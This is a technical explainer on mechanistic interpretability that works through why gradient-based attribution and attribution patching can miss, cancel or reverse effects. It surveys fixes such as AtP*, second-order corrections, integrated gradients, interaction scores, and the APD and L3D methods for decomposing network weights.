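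Another solver described the code as a plane in which texts with a country lie near the centre and the direction from the centre encodes food and sentiment. The solver showed that the network uses distance from the centre by moving activations inwards or outwards while keeping everything outside the plane fixed. Moving texts without a country inwards flipped the prediction for "country" in 82% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards flipped it in 99%.

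We can reduce such a code to one axis with simple numbers to see what a gradient method would do with it. Let u be the projection onto the food axis, with values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally common, and let the country output be r(u) = 2 − |u|. The scores below are calculated from this idealisation, not measured on BlueDot's network.

| Food | Country | u | r(u) | Slope of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 3 | −1 | −1 |
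| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| No | No | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The slope is 1 or −1 on every text, so no text lies in a flat region or at the symmetric point u = 0. But the slopes average to 0, so an analyst who averages gradients over the data will conclude that the country output doesn't depend on the food axis, although in this example it depends on nothing else. The mean absolute slope is 1, which reveals the dependence. Hanna and colleagues choose edges by absolute score to keep those with negative effects, but taking the absolute value after averaging can't recover slopes that have already cancelled.

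Not every formula cancels here. Gradient times input gives −|u|, which is −1 for texts with a country and −3 for texts without, so its average is −2. Attribution patching depends on which texts the analyst pairs:

| Change in u | What changes | Slope predicts | True change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Country | −2 | −2 |
| 1 to −3 | Country and food | +4 | −2 |
| 3 to −3 | Food | +6 | 0 |

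When the two texts differ only in whether they mention a country, the estimate is exact. When they also differ in food, the estimate has the wrong sign. Moving u from 1 towards −3 first raises r, which peaks at u = 0, and then lowers it by more than it rose. The slope at 1 captures only the initial rise. In the last row, the two texts differ only in food and the country output doesn't change, so the predicted effect of +6 is a false positive.

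Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove these errors. Suppose an analyst patches texts that mention a country with activations from random texts that don't. Half the pairs agree on food and half don't, so the average estimate is (−2 + 4)/2 = +1, against a true effect of −2. Patching in the opposite direction gives an average estimate of +3, against a true effect of +2. Averaging doesn't remove the 3-to-−3 error either, because the estimate for the reverse change, from −3 to 3, is also +6. Taking absolute values doesn't correct that error.

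Statisticians encounter the same cancellation when they try to recover a direction from data in which the response depends on a single projection of the inputs. The method in *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online SGD in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) works only if the average slope of the response is not zero, which the paper states as an assumption and which r(u) does not satisfy.

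A standard alternative is to average the outer product of each gradient with itself. Opposite slopes can't cancel because each is squared, and in the idealised code the squared slopes average 1. *A robust adaptive-to-model enhancement test for parametric single-index models* (2015) uses the averaged matrix to recover the relevant directions. One of the puzzle's solvers took a similar approach on the real network, computing the gradient of the country output for each text and finding that two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation among the gradients.

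Some methods treat agreement between gradients as evidence of importance. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients with respect to weights, and multiplies each unit's score by a measure of how closely the gradients in its part of the network agree in direction across inputs. Gradients that reverse from one input to the next would lower the score.

Solvers also disagreed about what to call the code. Some described it as a distance from zero and others as an XOR of food and country. The XOR of two yes/no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is. Let f be +1 for texts that mention food and −1 for the rest, and let c be the same for countries. The four values of u in the idealised code then follow the formula

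u = 2f − cf.

The term −cf is the XOR, since it equals +1 when exactly one of the features is present and −1 otherwise. The axis therefore stores food with a weight of 2 and the XOR of food and country with a weight of 1. We can also write the same formula as u = f(2 − c). Because 2 − c is either 1 or 3, the sign of u shows whether food is present, and the size of u shows whether country is present.

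The formula also explains why "country" becomes linear once food is known. Multiplying u by f gives 2 − c, which is linear in c. When the solver who described the code as an XOR did this on the real activations, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 43% to 93%. This does not mean that "country" is itself a combination of other features, since no XOR, AND or OR of two of the remaining seven features matched it in more than 51% of texts.

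### Features without a single direction

Concept activation vectors are a common way to measure how much an output depends on a feature that no single unit represents. The analyst trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations with the feature from activations without it, and takes the classifier's weights v as the feature's direction. The score for an input is the slope of the output along v, with v scaled to length 1. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, point out that the method assumes a linear classifier can separate the two groups.

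If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, the direction of its weights is arbitrary. In the magnitude code, where the ideal weights are zero, a classifier trained on a finite sample will have small weights that reflect chance differences between the groups. Suppose one sample gives (0.02, −0.01) and another gives (−0.01, 0.02). Scaling to length 1 turns these into (0.89, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). If the output is the size of h₁, its gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0), so the score is 0.89 with the first sample and −0.45 with the second, even though the network and the input are the same. Testing the classifier on new texts before using its weights would reveal the problem, because its accuracy would be about 50%.

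A feature can also have a clear direction at each point but no single direction that holds everywhere. Bai and colleagues consider features that are nonlinear functions of the activations. For a simple case, based on the circular arrangements that researchers have found for days of the week, suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the output is the angle in radians. At 0°, a small step forward along the circle goes straight up, in the direction (0, 1), and at 180° it goes straight down. The slope of the output along the fixed direction (0, 1) is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°, and averages zero around the circle. The output depends equally on the angle at all three points, but a score based on the fixed direction is correct at the first, misses the feature at the second and has the wrong sign at the third.

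Bai and colleagues propose replacing the fixed direction with a local one. They train a model g, which may be nonlinear, to predict the feature from the activations. The score is the dot product of the gradients of g and the output, divided by the squared length of g's gradient. In the idealised country code, both g and the output equal 2 − |u|, so their slopes change sign together and the score is 1 on all four texts. The method still fails at symmetric points, where g has no slope.

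The experiments ranked labelled concepts by importance and measured recall among the top 30. The local direction beat concept activation vectors by 6% at each method's best layer and by 30% averaged over layers. The larger average gain fits the idea that concepts are harder to separate linearly at some layers than at others. A fixed direction can work well, but the analyst needs to check that one exists for the concept at the chosen layer.

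Even a perfectly linear feature can get a misleading score if the analyst ignores scale. Bai and colleagues give an example with two concepts, x₀ and x₁, and an output of 0.1x₀ + x₁, so the second concept matters ten times as much per unit. A hidden layer stores the first concept at a hundredth of its size, as h₀ = 0.01x₀, and the second unchanged, as h₁ = x₁. The output is then 10h₀ + h₁, so the slopes along unit-length directions in the hidden layer are 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, which reverses their order. This happens because the slopes measure the effect of one unit of activation, and one unit of h₀ corresponds to a hundred units of x₀. They add that such extreme differences in scale are probably rare in well-trained networks.

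### Symptoms of each cause

The same score can have several causes, but how it responds to changes in the run, the averaging or the number of units patched together depends on the cause. The table lists a turning point crossed by a large change as a separate cause because it produced the wrong sign in the country example.

| Cause | Symptom | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region | The score is near zero on one run of a pair and too large on the other | Miss |
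| Symmetric point | The slope is zero, but moving the activation either way changes the output in the same direction | Miss |
| Product with two or more factors at zero | Slopes and single interventions all give zero, but changing the factors together changes the output | Miss of the combination |
| Cancellation in averaging | Slopes are large on individual inputs but have opposite signs, so their mean is near zero | Miss |
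| Change that crosses a turning point | The estimate has the opposite sign to the intervention, or is large where the intervention has no effect | Wrong sign or false alarm |
| Fixed direction for a feature that has none | The score changes with the classifier's training sample, or reverses from input to input | Miss, false alarm or wrong sign |

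## Second-order, path-based and exact checks on a gradient reading

An analyst who doubts a gradient score can recompute part of the network exactly, use more derivatives or run the intervention itself. The checks below are in rough order of how much compute they need, starting with the least.

### Recomputing attention weights

The first repairs date from 2024 and address misses caused by flat regions of the softmax. AtP*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights after patching a query or key, then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient therefore only has to approximate the part of the network after the softmax. In the earlier example, where a score moves from 6 to 0, AtP* uses the true change in the weight, −0.498, instead of the −0.015 estimated from the softmax's slope. Doing this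 for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

AtP* also addresses misses that occur when a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. For example, if these effects are 10 and −9, the total is 1, but a gradient that overstates the second by 10% gives an estimate of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To disrupt the cancellation, AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues found that this method helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation depends on the prompt.

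These repairs do not correct for most nonlinearities outside attention. Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP* and tested it on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. AtP* lowered the error of attribution patching from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons scored before their nonlinearity.

### Taking the gradient at the midpoint

Another fix that needs little compute is to take the gradient halfway between the old and new activations, as *Whose Effect Is It?* does. If M = u² and u moves from 0 to 1, the slope at 0.5 is 1, so the estimated change is 1, which is the true change. The estimate is exact for any quadratic function, because its average slope along a straight line equals its slope at the midpoint. When the patch replaces a whole state, the method needs only one forward and one backward pass at the midpoint.

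The repair fails when the patch makes only part of the change. Let Δ be the full change, δ the part that the patch makes, and H the matrix of second derivatives at the midpoint of Δ. The true effect then differs from the midpoint estimate by ½δᵀH(δ − Δ), plus terms of third order. The second-order term is zero if δ = Δ. For M = uv, with both factors moving from 0 to 1, the slope at the midpoint is ½ for each factor. The two slopes add up to the correct joint effect of 1, but patching u alone has no effect because v is still 0, so the estimate of ½ for u is wrong.

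*Whose Effect Is It?* measured these errors at the last internal state before the output, in 13 language models. The test sets contained every pair of inputs in both directions. The midpoint estimate's average error over such a set should be about half the ordinary estimate's, with the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio was −0.52. An analyst can therefore cancel most of the error by giving the midpoint estimate twice the weight of the ordinary one. This setting is favourable, though, because only a normalisation and a linear map follow that state. The same relation may not hold when a single position deeper in the network is patched.

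### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient at the starting point and estimate its error from the curvature there. If a patch changes a unit's activations from a to a + δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term on the right is the attribution patching score. The second uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the unit's activations. H includes the downstream curvature that causes most of the error, as the last section described. The remainder is at most L|δ|³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path.

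The Hessian H is too large to compute in full, but the correction requires only its product with δ. The analyst first computes the gradient g in a form that can be differentiated again. Differentiating g·δ then gives Hδ, and the correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. On Pythia-410M, this raised the total time for all components from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt.

For M = u² at u = 0, the second derivative is 2, so the correction for a move to 1 or −1 is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which is the true effect. For M = uv at (0, 0), only the mixed second derivative is nonzero. Moving both factors to 1 gives a correction of 1, which is also the true effect. Moving only one factor gives 0, which is correct for a single patch, but we still can't tell from that score that the network uses the pair.

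The calculation is fast because it handles all components at once. As Zhang and Wang describe it, they differentiate with every component's change included and then read off each component's share, which therefore includes interactions with the other components. In the uv example, each factor's share would be ½, although patching either one alone has an effect of 0. Their formal definition avoids this by using only the component's own second derivatives, but computing those exactly takes a separate product for each component. Flipping the sign of each component's change at random and averaging over several draws takes less computation, and the interaction terms tend to cancel. Zhang and colleagues use randomised estimates of these second derivatives as a comparison method.

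### The reliability score

The second-order term also indicates which scores need attention. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|,

the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A value well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, provided the remainder is small. At a value near 1, the correction is large enough to cancel the estimate or double it. If the original estimate is exactly zero, the convention is to treat R as infinite and flag the unit.

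For example, attention head L4H11 in GPT-2 had a true effect of 0.765 on the task of identifying who receives an object, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang propose Screen–Flag–Fix, which computes attribution patching scores for all components, flags those whose R exceeds a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones. On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, using 28% of the compute. On three other models, a threshold of 0.3 saved more compute by flagging 7% to 19% of components, but reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

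The score is a useful but imprecise detector of bad estimates. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off. The score did much better, with an AUC above 0.97, when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest true effects. It is therefore more reliable for an analyst looking for large effects than it is overall.

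A flagged unit's score can still be wrong after correction. For the attention score that moves from 6 to 0, the first-order estimate is −0.015 and the correction is −0.044, so R is about 3 and the unit is flagged. But the corrected estimate of −0.059 is still far from the true −0.498. For the flat ReLU function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, both terms are zero. The convention flags the unit, but the correction leaves its score at zero.

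### Taking several steps

When the change is too large for one correction, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal steps. They recompute the gradient and the second-order term at each step and add up the results. For a smooth function, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K².

The tests of the single-step and multi-step corrections used models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to identify who receives an object, complete facts, and complete a range of years with a later year. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time and averages the slope over ten points.

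| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

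The second row shows the paper's headline result, an error reduction of up to 82%. On factual completion with the same model, the reduction was 8%. In the fourth row, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change was too large to approximate from the curvature at the starting point.

The errors of integrated gradients on factual completion are puzzling, because moving one head along its own path should give that head's exact effect once the steps are small enough. Using too few points can't fully explain the errors on Pythia-410M, since the error on the recipient task was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. The calculation must also differ in some other way from the intervention it estimates, so these figures don't show the best accuracy a path-based method can reach.

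Zhang and Wang also compared the five-step correction with integrated gradients at ten backward passes per head. The two were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. They also report that the correction beat integrated gradients on Pythia-410M's recipient task with 3.5 times less compute, but that comparison uses the 35-point version of integrated gradients, which did worse than the 10-point version.

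Using a separate path for each unit takes more compute than activation patching, the intervention it is meant to replace. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so a ten-point path for each head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Measuring every head's effect exactly by patching takes 1,024 forward passes.

Path-based methods save compute only when all the units share one path, but the scores then divide up the effect of changing all the units together. For M = uv, a shared path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each factor a score of ½, whereas a separate path for each factor, with the other held at 0, gives 0. The scores of ½ show that the network uses the pair, while the zeros correctly predict that patching either factor alone has no effect.

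The placement of the points matters too. Walker and colleagues first measure only the output along the path, then put most of the points where it changes fastest. In the image example from the last section, 31 of 50 points fell in the first fifth of the path. They also weight each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point. With this weighting, 50 well-placed points gave maps as clear as 600 evenly spaced ones. The weighting removes noise from flat regions, but the scores no longer measure the size of an effect. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, their formula gives a score of 2, while the output changes by 1.

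### The checks on the earlier examples

The table applies four estimates to functions from the last section. The path estimate divides the change into four equal steps and takes the slope at the midpoint of each. The second-order estimate includes the gradient term. A ReLU's slope at zero again counts as zero, and its second derivative counts as zero everywhere.

| Function and change | True effect | Gradient | Second-order | One midpoint | Four-step path |
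|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u², 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| uv, both 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of three factors, all 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention weight, score 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.059 | −0.271 | −0.498 |
| Country output 2 − \|u\|, 1 to −3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −2 |

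The first two rows both represent a magnitude code, but the second-order term corrects the gradient reading only for the smooth one. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its curvature is zero at almost every point.

In the fifth row, the midpoints of the four steps are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, where the slopes are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each slope by the step of −0.5 and adding the results gives −1. This is exact because the bend at x = 1 falls on a boundary between steps. With three steps, the estimate is −0.67. The multi-step method of Zhang and Wang takes the slope at the start of each step, so it gives −0.5 with four steps and −0.98 with a hundred. A simple safeguard is to double the number of steps and check whether the result changes.

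The path also corrects the sign in the last row, but it can't correct a poor choice of pairs. If an analyst averages signed effects over changes in both directions, the effects will still cancel, even if each one is exact.

### Patching a shortlist exactly

Patching the units with the largest gradient scores exposes false alarms, which are units that score high but have no effect. It doesn't expose misses, which are units that have an effect but score low, because those units aren't patched.

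Kramár and colleagues look for missed units by patching random subsets of the units outside the shortlist. For each unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any unit the shortlist has missed. On a single prompt pair with one large miss, the bound reached the missed unit's true effect fairly early in the sampling.

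The test assumes that the effects of units roughly add up. Suppose M = uv with both factors at 0, and each unit enters a subset with probability p. A subset that contains u has an effect only if it also contains v, so u appears to have an effect of p. When subsets are small, p is small, and an important pair can look negligible.

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched units. Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of units from across the range of scores, take the median error of attribution patching on that sample, and add it to every unmeasured score. They use the remaining compute to patch the units with the largest scores. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to patch only the units with the largest scores. The gain depends on most errors having the same sign,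 because no single correction could help if half the scores were too high by 1 and half too low by 1.

When there are many prompts, the method learns a separate correction for each component from exact measurements on a few of them. This cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, on the kind of task where the second-order correction had helped least. The exact measurements are worth the extra computation only when an analysis covers more than a few thousand prompts.

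An exact check has to make the same change whose effect the gradient score estimates. Some methods patch only one direction of a state and train that direction to change the output as much as possible. *Whose Effect Is It?* compared directions trained this way with patches of the whole state at 18,221 locations in six language models, and the trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching the whole state, so a larger effect from a trained direction isn't evidence that the gradient missed something.

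### Interaction scores and joint patching

When a feature depends on several units together, the standard measure for a pair is the interaction score, the difference between the effect of patching both units and the sum of their separate effects:

I(u, v) = M(both patched) − M(only u patched) − M(only v patched) + M(neither patched).

If M = uv and both factors move from 0 to 1, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which reveals a dependence that doesn't show up in either single patch. If M is the larger of u and v and both move from 1 to 0, the score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The score is negative because either unit alone can keep M at 1.

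*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) calls the first pattern synergy and the second redundancy, and measures them separately. A single interaction score is synergy minus redundancy, so it can be close to zero when a pair has both. The paper examined ten GPT-2 heads, which form 45 pairs, on the recipient task. Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 showed almost no effect when patched alone but contributed through their pairs.

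Head 4.11 is the same head as L4H11, which had the seventh-largest effect in Zhang and Wang's test. They replaced its activation with one from a prompt with a different name, whereas the later paper used the head's average activation. Whether a head looks unimportant on its own can therefore depend on the replacement as well as on the other heads it interacts with, and trying a second replacement takes much less computation than testing pairs.

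Interactions between heads can be substantial. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions on the same task between four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and eleven others from the known circuit. All 44 scores were nonzero, ranging from −0.503 to +0.630 in units of the logit difference. The 36 scores involving heads that detect repeated or preceding words were negative, and the eight involving heads that lower the correct name's logit were positive. Adding up single effects would therefore give the wrong total for this circuit. These heads were already known to work together, so the result doesn't show how common interactions are among arbitrary pairs.

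In other settings, a partner adds very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* patched the state at one region of a sentence together with one other region in the same layer and measured what the first added. Where the procedure chose a second region, the median gain over patching the first alone was 0.2% of the effect of switching the whole input. The patched units are whole states at a position, which may already contain both factors of a product that would be split between two separate heads.

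Once the analyst has patched every unit alone, the interaction score for each pair takes one more run. With n units there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so scoring every pair takes 10,296 more runs for GPT-2's 144 heads and 523,776 for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads.

Second derivatives can screen for interactions with less computation. The estimated interaction of u and v is the change in u, times the change in v, times the mixed second derivative of M. This estimate is exact for uv. Zhang and Wang say that screening all pairs takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products, but n are enough in principle, because one product along the change in u gives u's mixed derivatives with every other unit. The screen still misses any interaction whose mixed second derivative is zero at the starting point. For ReLU(u + v − 1) at (0, 0), the estimate is 0 and the true interaction score is 1.

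An analyst can also patch units in groups. If patching a whole layer changes the output but patching any single unit does not, units in the layer must interact. To find them, the analyst can split the layer into halves and patch each one. If one half has an effect, the analyst splits it again. If neither does, the effect depends on units in both, and the analyst can keep one half patched while dividing the other. A group patch can also miss an effect, since flipping both factors of a product code leaves the output unchanged.

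### Choosing a check

The right check depends on how many units are in question and what the analyst wants to claim about them.

1. Start with attribution patching, using pairs of inputs that differ in the feature and in little else, and run it in both directions. Score neurons after their nonlinearity and recompute the attention weights for queries and keys. Then patch the highest-scoring units exactly, along with a random sample of the rest. The gradient is sufficient if its errors on these units are too small to affect the conclusion, whether that is a ranking or the size of an effect.

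2. If the errors are too large and there are too many units to patch, add the second-order term, but only in a network with smooth nonlinearities and where most reliability scores are well below 1. Integrate along a shared path if the network uses ReLUs, if the scores are near 1 or above, or if the two directions disagree. Increase the number of steps until the result stops changing. Treat the scores as shares of a joint effect, and don't report them as the effects of single patches.

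3. Patch a unit exactly before naming it in a conclusion, whether the claim is that it matters or that it doesn't. If the list is short enough to patch in full, skip the second step. To claim that no other single unit has a large effect, patch random subsets of the remainder and report the bound.

4. Patch units jointly if the hypothesis involves a combination, such as a query and a key, or if one unit may be a backup for another. Do the same if the separate effects don't add up to the effect of patching the whole group. Test the combinations that the hypothesis names first, and search all pairs only among a few dozen units. If every pair gives zero but the whole group has an effect, the network may be combining three or more units.

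## Attributing an output to parts of the weights by gradient

Activations show what a network has stored for a given input, while the weights determine how it computes and uses those activations. Patching can show that the output depends on a "mentions a country" feature at some layer, but not which weights detect country names or use that feature to produce an answer.

One computation can also span several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, so no single neuron or layer corresponds to it. But if we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the fact can correspond to a parameter component, which is a vector of the same length with zeros for the weights that play no part. Braun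 and colleagues look for mechanisms in the full weight vector because training builds the network by making small changes to that vector.

They also criticize sparse dictionary learning, a common method that describes activations as sums of a few directions from a learned list. A longer list can split the same features ever more finely, even if the layer only applies one simple linear map. Parameter components have to add up to the network's actual weights, which limits this splitting.

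### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It leaves the trained network unchanged and trains a set of components P₁, …, P_C, each the same size as the network's weight vector θ. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and compute the slope of every output with respect to every weight.
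2. Use these slopes to score each component on each input.
3. Select the highest-scoring components across the batch (a "batch top-k"). For each input, add up its selected components and run the network again with only those weights.
4. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The score of component c on input x is

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ × P_c,ᵢ )² ],

where d is the number of outputs, fₒ is one output and i runs over the weights. The inner sum is a first-order estimate of how much fₒ would fall if we removed the component. This is attribution patching applied to weights, with zero as the replacement value. Squaring before averaging stops positive and negative effects on different outputs from cancelling.

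The formula is easier to interpret for a component that reads from one direction v in a layer's incoming activations and writes to one direction u in the layer's result. For a single output, the inner sum is the projection of the incoming activations onto v times the slope of the output along u. The score is zero if the activations have no projection onto v, which is correct because removing the component would change nothing. The score is also zero if the output is flat along u, but removing the component may still change the output in that case.

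The three losses are:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between the sum of all the components and the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the network's output and the output of the run that uses only the selected components.
- **Simplicity:** a penalty on the number of separate directions that each selected component reads from and writes to. This number is the rank of its weight matrices. Rank has no useful gradient, so APD penalises the matrices' singular values, raised to a power below 1.

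These losses alone don't guarantee that the components describe the network's own mechanisms. For example, someone could train an unrelated specialist network for each task and define a last component as θ minus their sum. The components would add up to θ, and one specialist would be enough for each task, but none of the components would show how the original network works.

To exclude such solutions, Braun and colleagues require that the output stay the same when any combination of unused components is partly or completely removed. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so APD relies on the gradient score to estimate which components the network uses. An error in the score can do more harm here than in a ranking of neurons, because APD also uses the scores to decide which components to train on each input.

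### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they clearly expected certain components to be correct. The simplest was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Only a few features are active in each input. Each feature uses one column of W, so the expected components are the columns.

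| Network | Average cosine similarity to the true columns | Average length relative to the true columns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The components APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 7% to 11% too short. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could not have found them, because it gives at most two parts for a matrix with two rows. But APD was hard to train on the smaller network, and it needed gradients from the sum of the components rather than from the original network.

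The next network had 100 input features and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. For each input xᵢ, the target output was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so the network seemed to compute more ReLU functions than it had neurons. APD started with 130 components, because some stop being selected during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then tested the network with random halves of the components removed. The output changed little if the active feature's component remained, but the error rose sharply if that component was removed. Some components also held part of a second function.

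A later paper, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on whether this network performs 100 separate computations. The paper, one of whose authors also worked on APD, traces the network's good performance to noise. The network stores its inputs along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so each feature's output picks up small amounts of the others. This mixing changes what the hidden layer has to learn. Without it, an equivalent network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. Fine-tuning a trained network on targets without the mixing also removed its advantage.

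APD's components still reproduce the network's response to each input, but we can no longer assume that the network contains 100 distinct mechanisms. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a version of the network trained to minimise the fourth power of the error probably does compute more functions than it has neurons, so that version may be a better test of APD.

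To test APD on computations that span layers, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25. APD, now with 200 components, found components that used neurons in both layers, though more of them held two functions than in the single-layer network. This is the most direct evidence that the method can follow a computation across layers, but it comes from the same task that Bhagat and colleagues question.

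Some of the mixing comes from the choice of k. Each input had one active feature on average. APD spread some functions over several components when it selected an average of 1.28 components per input, and more often put two functions into one component when it selected 1. In a real network, the analyst wouldn't know the right number in advance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a summary of the paper from Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the researchers worked, says that the results took a lot of tuning and that top-k selection probably caused the remaining mixing.

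Braun and colleagues also suggest the gradient scores may be one reason APD is fragile. They mention the saturated softmax as one source of error, and propose trying integrated gradients or learning which components can be masked for each input.

### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (April 2025), Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduce L3D, a method that splits up the gradients instead of the weights. L3D looks for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, a few of which can approximate the gradient for any one input.

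Gradient attribution requires a single number to differentiate. L3D uses the divergence D between the network's output on one input and a reference, which is its output on another input chosen at random. For networks that predict probabilities, D is the KL divergence. The reference comes from a different input because the KL divergence between the unmodified network's output and itself has zero gradient. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or the average output as the reference, but a uniform output does not depend on the data, and averaging can remove correlations between outputs.

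L3D learns two linear maps. The first turns each gradient into a list of coefficients, one for each subnetwork. L3D keeps the 10% of coefficients in the batch with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The second map turns the remaining coefficients back into a gradient. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between the original and reconstructed gradients, divided by the length of the original.

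Unlike APD's components, the subnetworks don't have to add up to the network's weights, and a subnetwork's direction is equivalent to its opposite. An analyst therefore tests a subnetwork by moving the weights in that direction and measuring which outputs change.

L3D found all five features in the toy model of superposition with two dimensions. It found one subnetwork per feature, and the subnetworks' directions were nearly parallel to the true ones. The reconstruction error was still 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active at the same time.

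The second network computed weighted sums of 10 features using five hidden units. L3D again found one subnetwork per input feature, with an error of 6.4%. Because the subnetworks share weights in this network, Chrisman and colleagues also checked whether they could recover the sums' true coefficients from the subnetworks. The recovered values had an r² of 0.92 with the true ones.

In the third network, 30 features appeared in six groups of five, and the features in a group were always active together. L3D found one subnetwork for each group and left two subnetworks unused. A group's computation should have rank 5, but subnetworks of rank 1 reconstructed the gradients almost as well. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a subnetwork has the same rank as the computation it represents.

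The fourth network had five inputs between −1 and 1 and four hidden layers of 10 neurons, and it had to output the square of each input. L3D found one subnetwork per input, but the error was 32%. Moving the weights along a subnetwork changed the matching output much more than the other outputs, even over fairly long distances. Moving along two subnetworks at once had mostly independent effects.

Chrisman and colleagues say the high error probably came from keeping only 10% of the coefficients, which, with five subnetworks, allows an average of half a subnetwork per input. But the five-feature superposition model had an error of only 19% under the same limit, so the limit alone may not explain the result.

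Another possible cause is that the network uses different weights to square positive and negative inputs. If so, the gradients for one feature point in more than one direction, and a single subnetwork can't reconstruct them all. The error fell when Chrisman and colleagues used more subnetworks, but this also raised the number of subnetworks L3D could keep per input, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

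### A flat output hides a weight

Both methods start from the slope of the output with respect to the weights, so they inherit the problem of flat regions. Let

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx),

with w = 2 and x = 1. This is the flat function from the earlier sections, with wx = 2 as its input, so the slope with respect to w is 0 and the attribution is 0 × 2 = 0. But setting w to zero lowers f from 1 to 0. The weight accounts for the whole output and gets no credit for it.

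Every component's attribution from w is zero however APD divides w among them, because each component's share is multiplied by the same slope of zero. If APD leaves w out of the second run, the output is 0 instead of 1, and the minimality loss trains the selected components to make up the difference.

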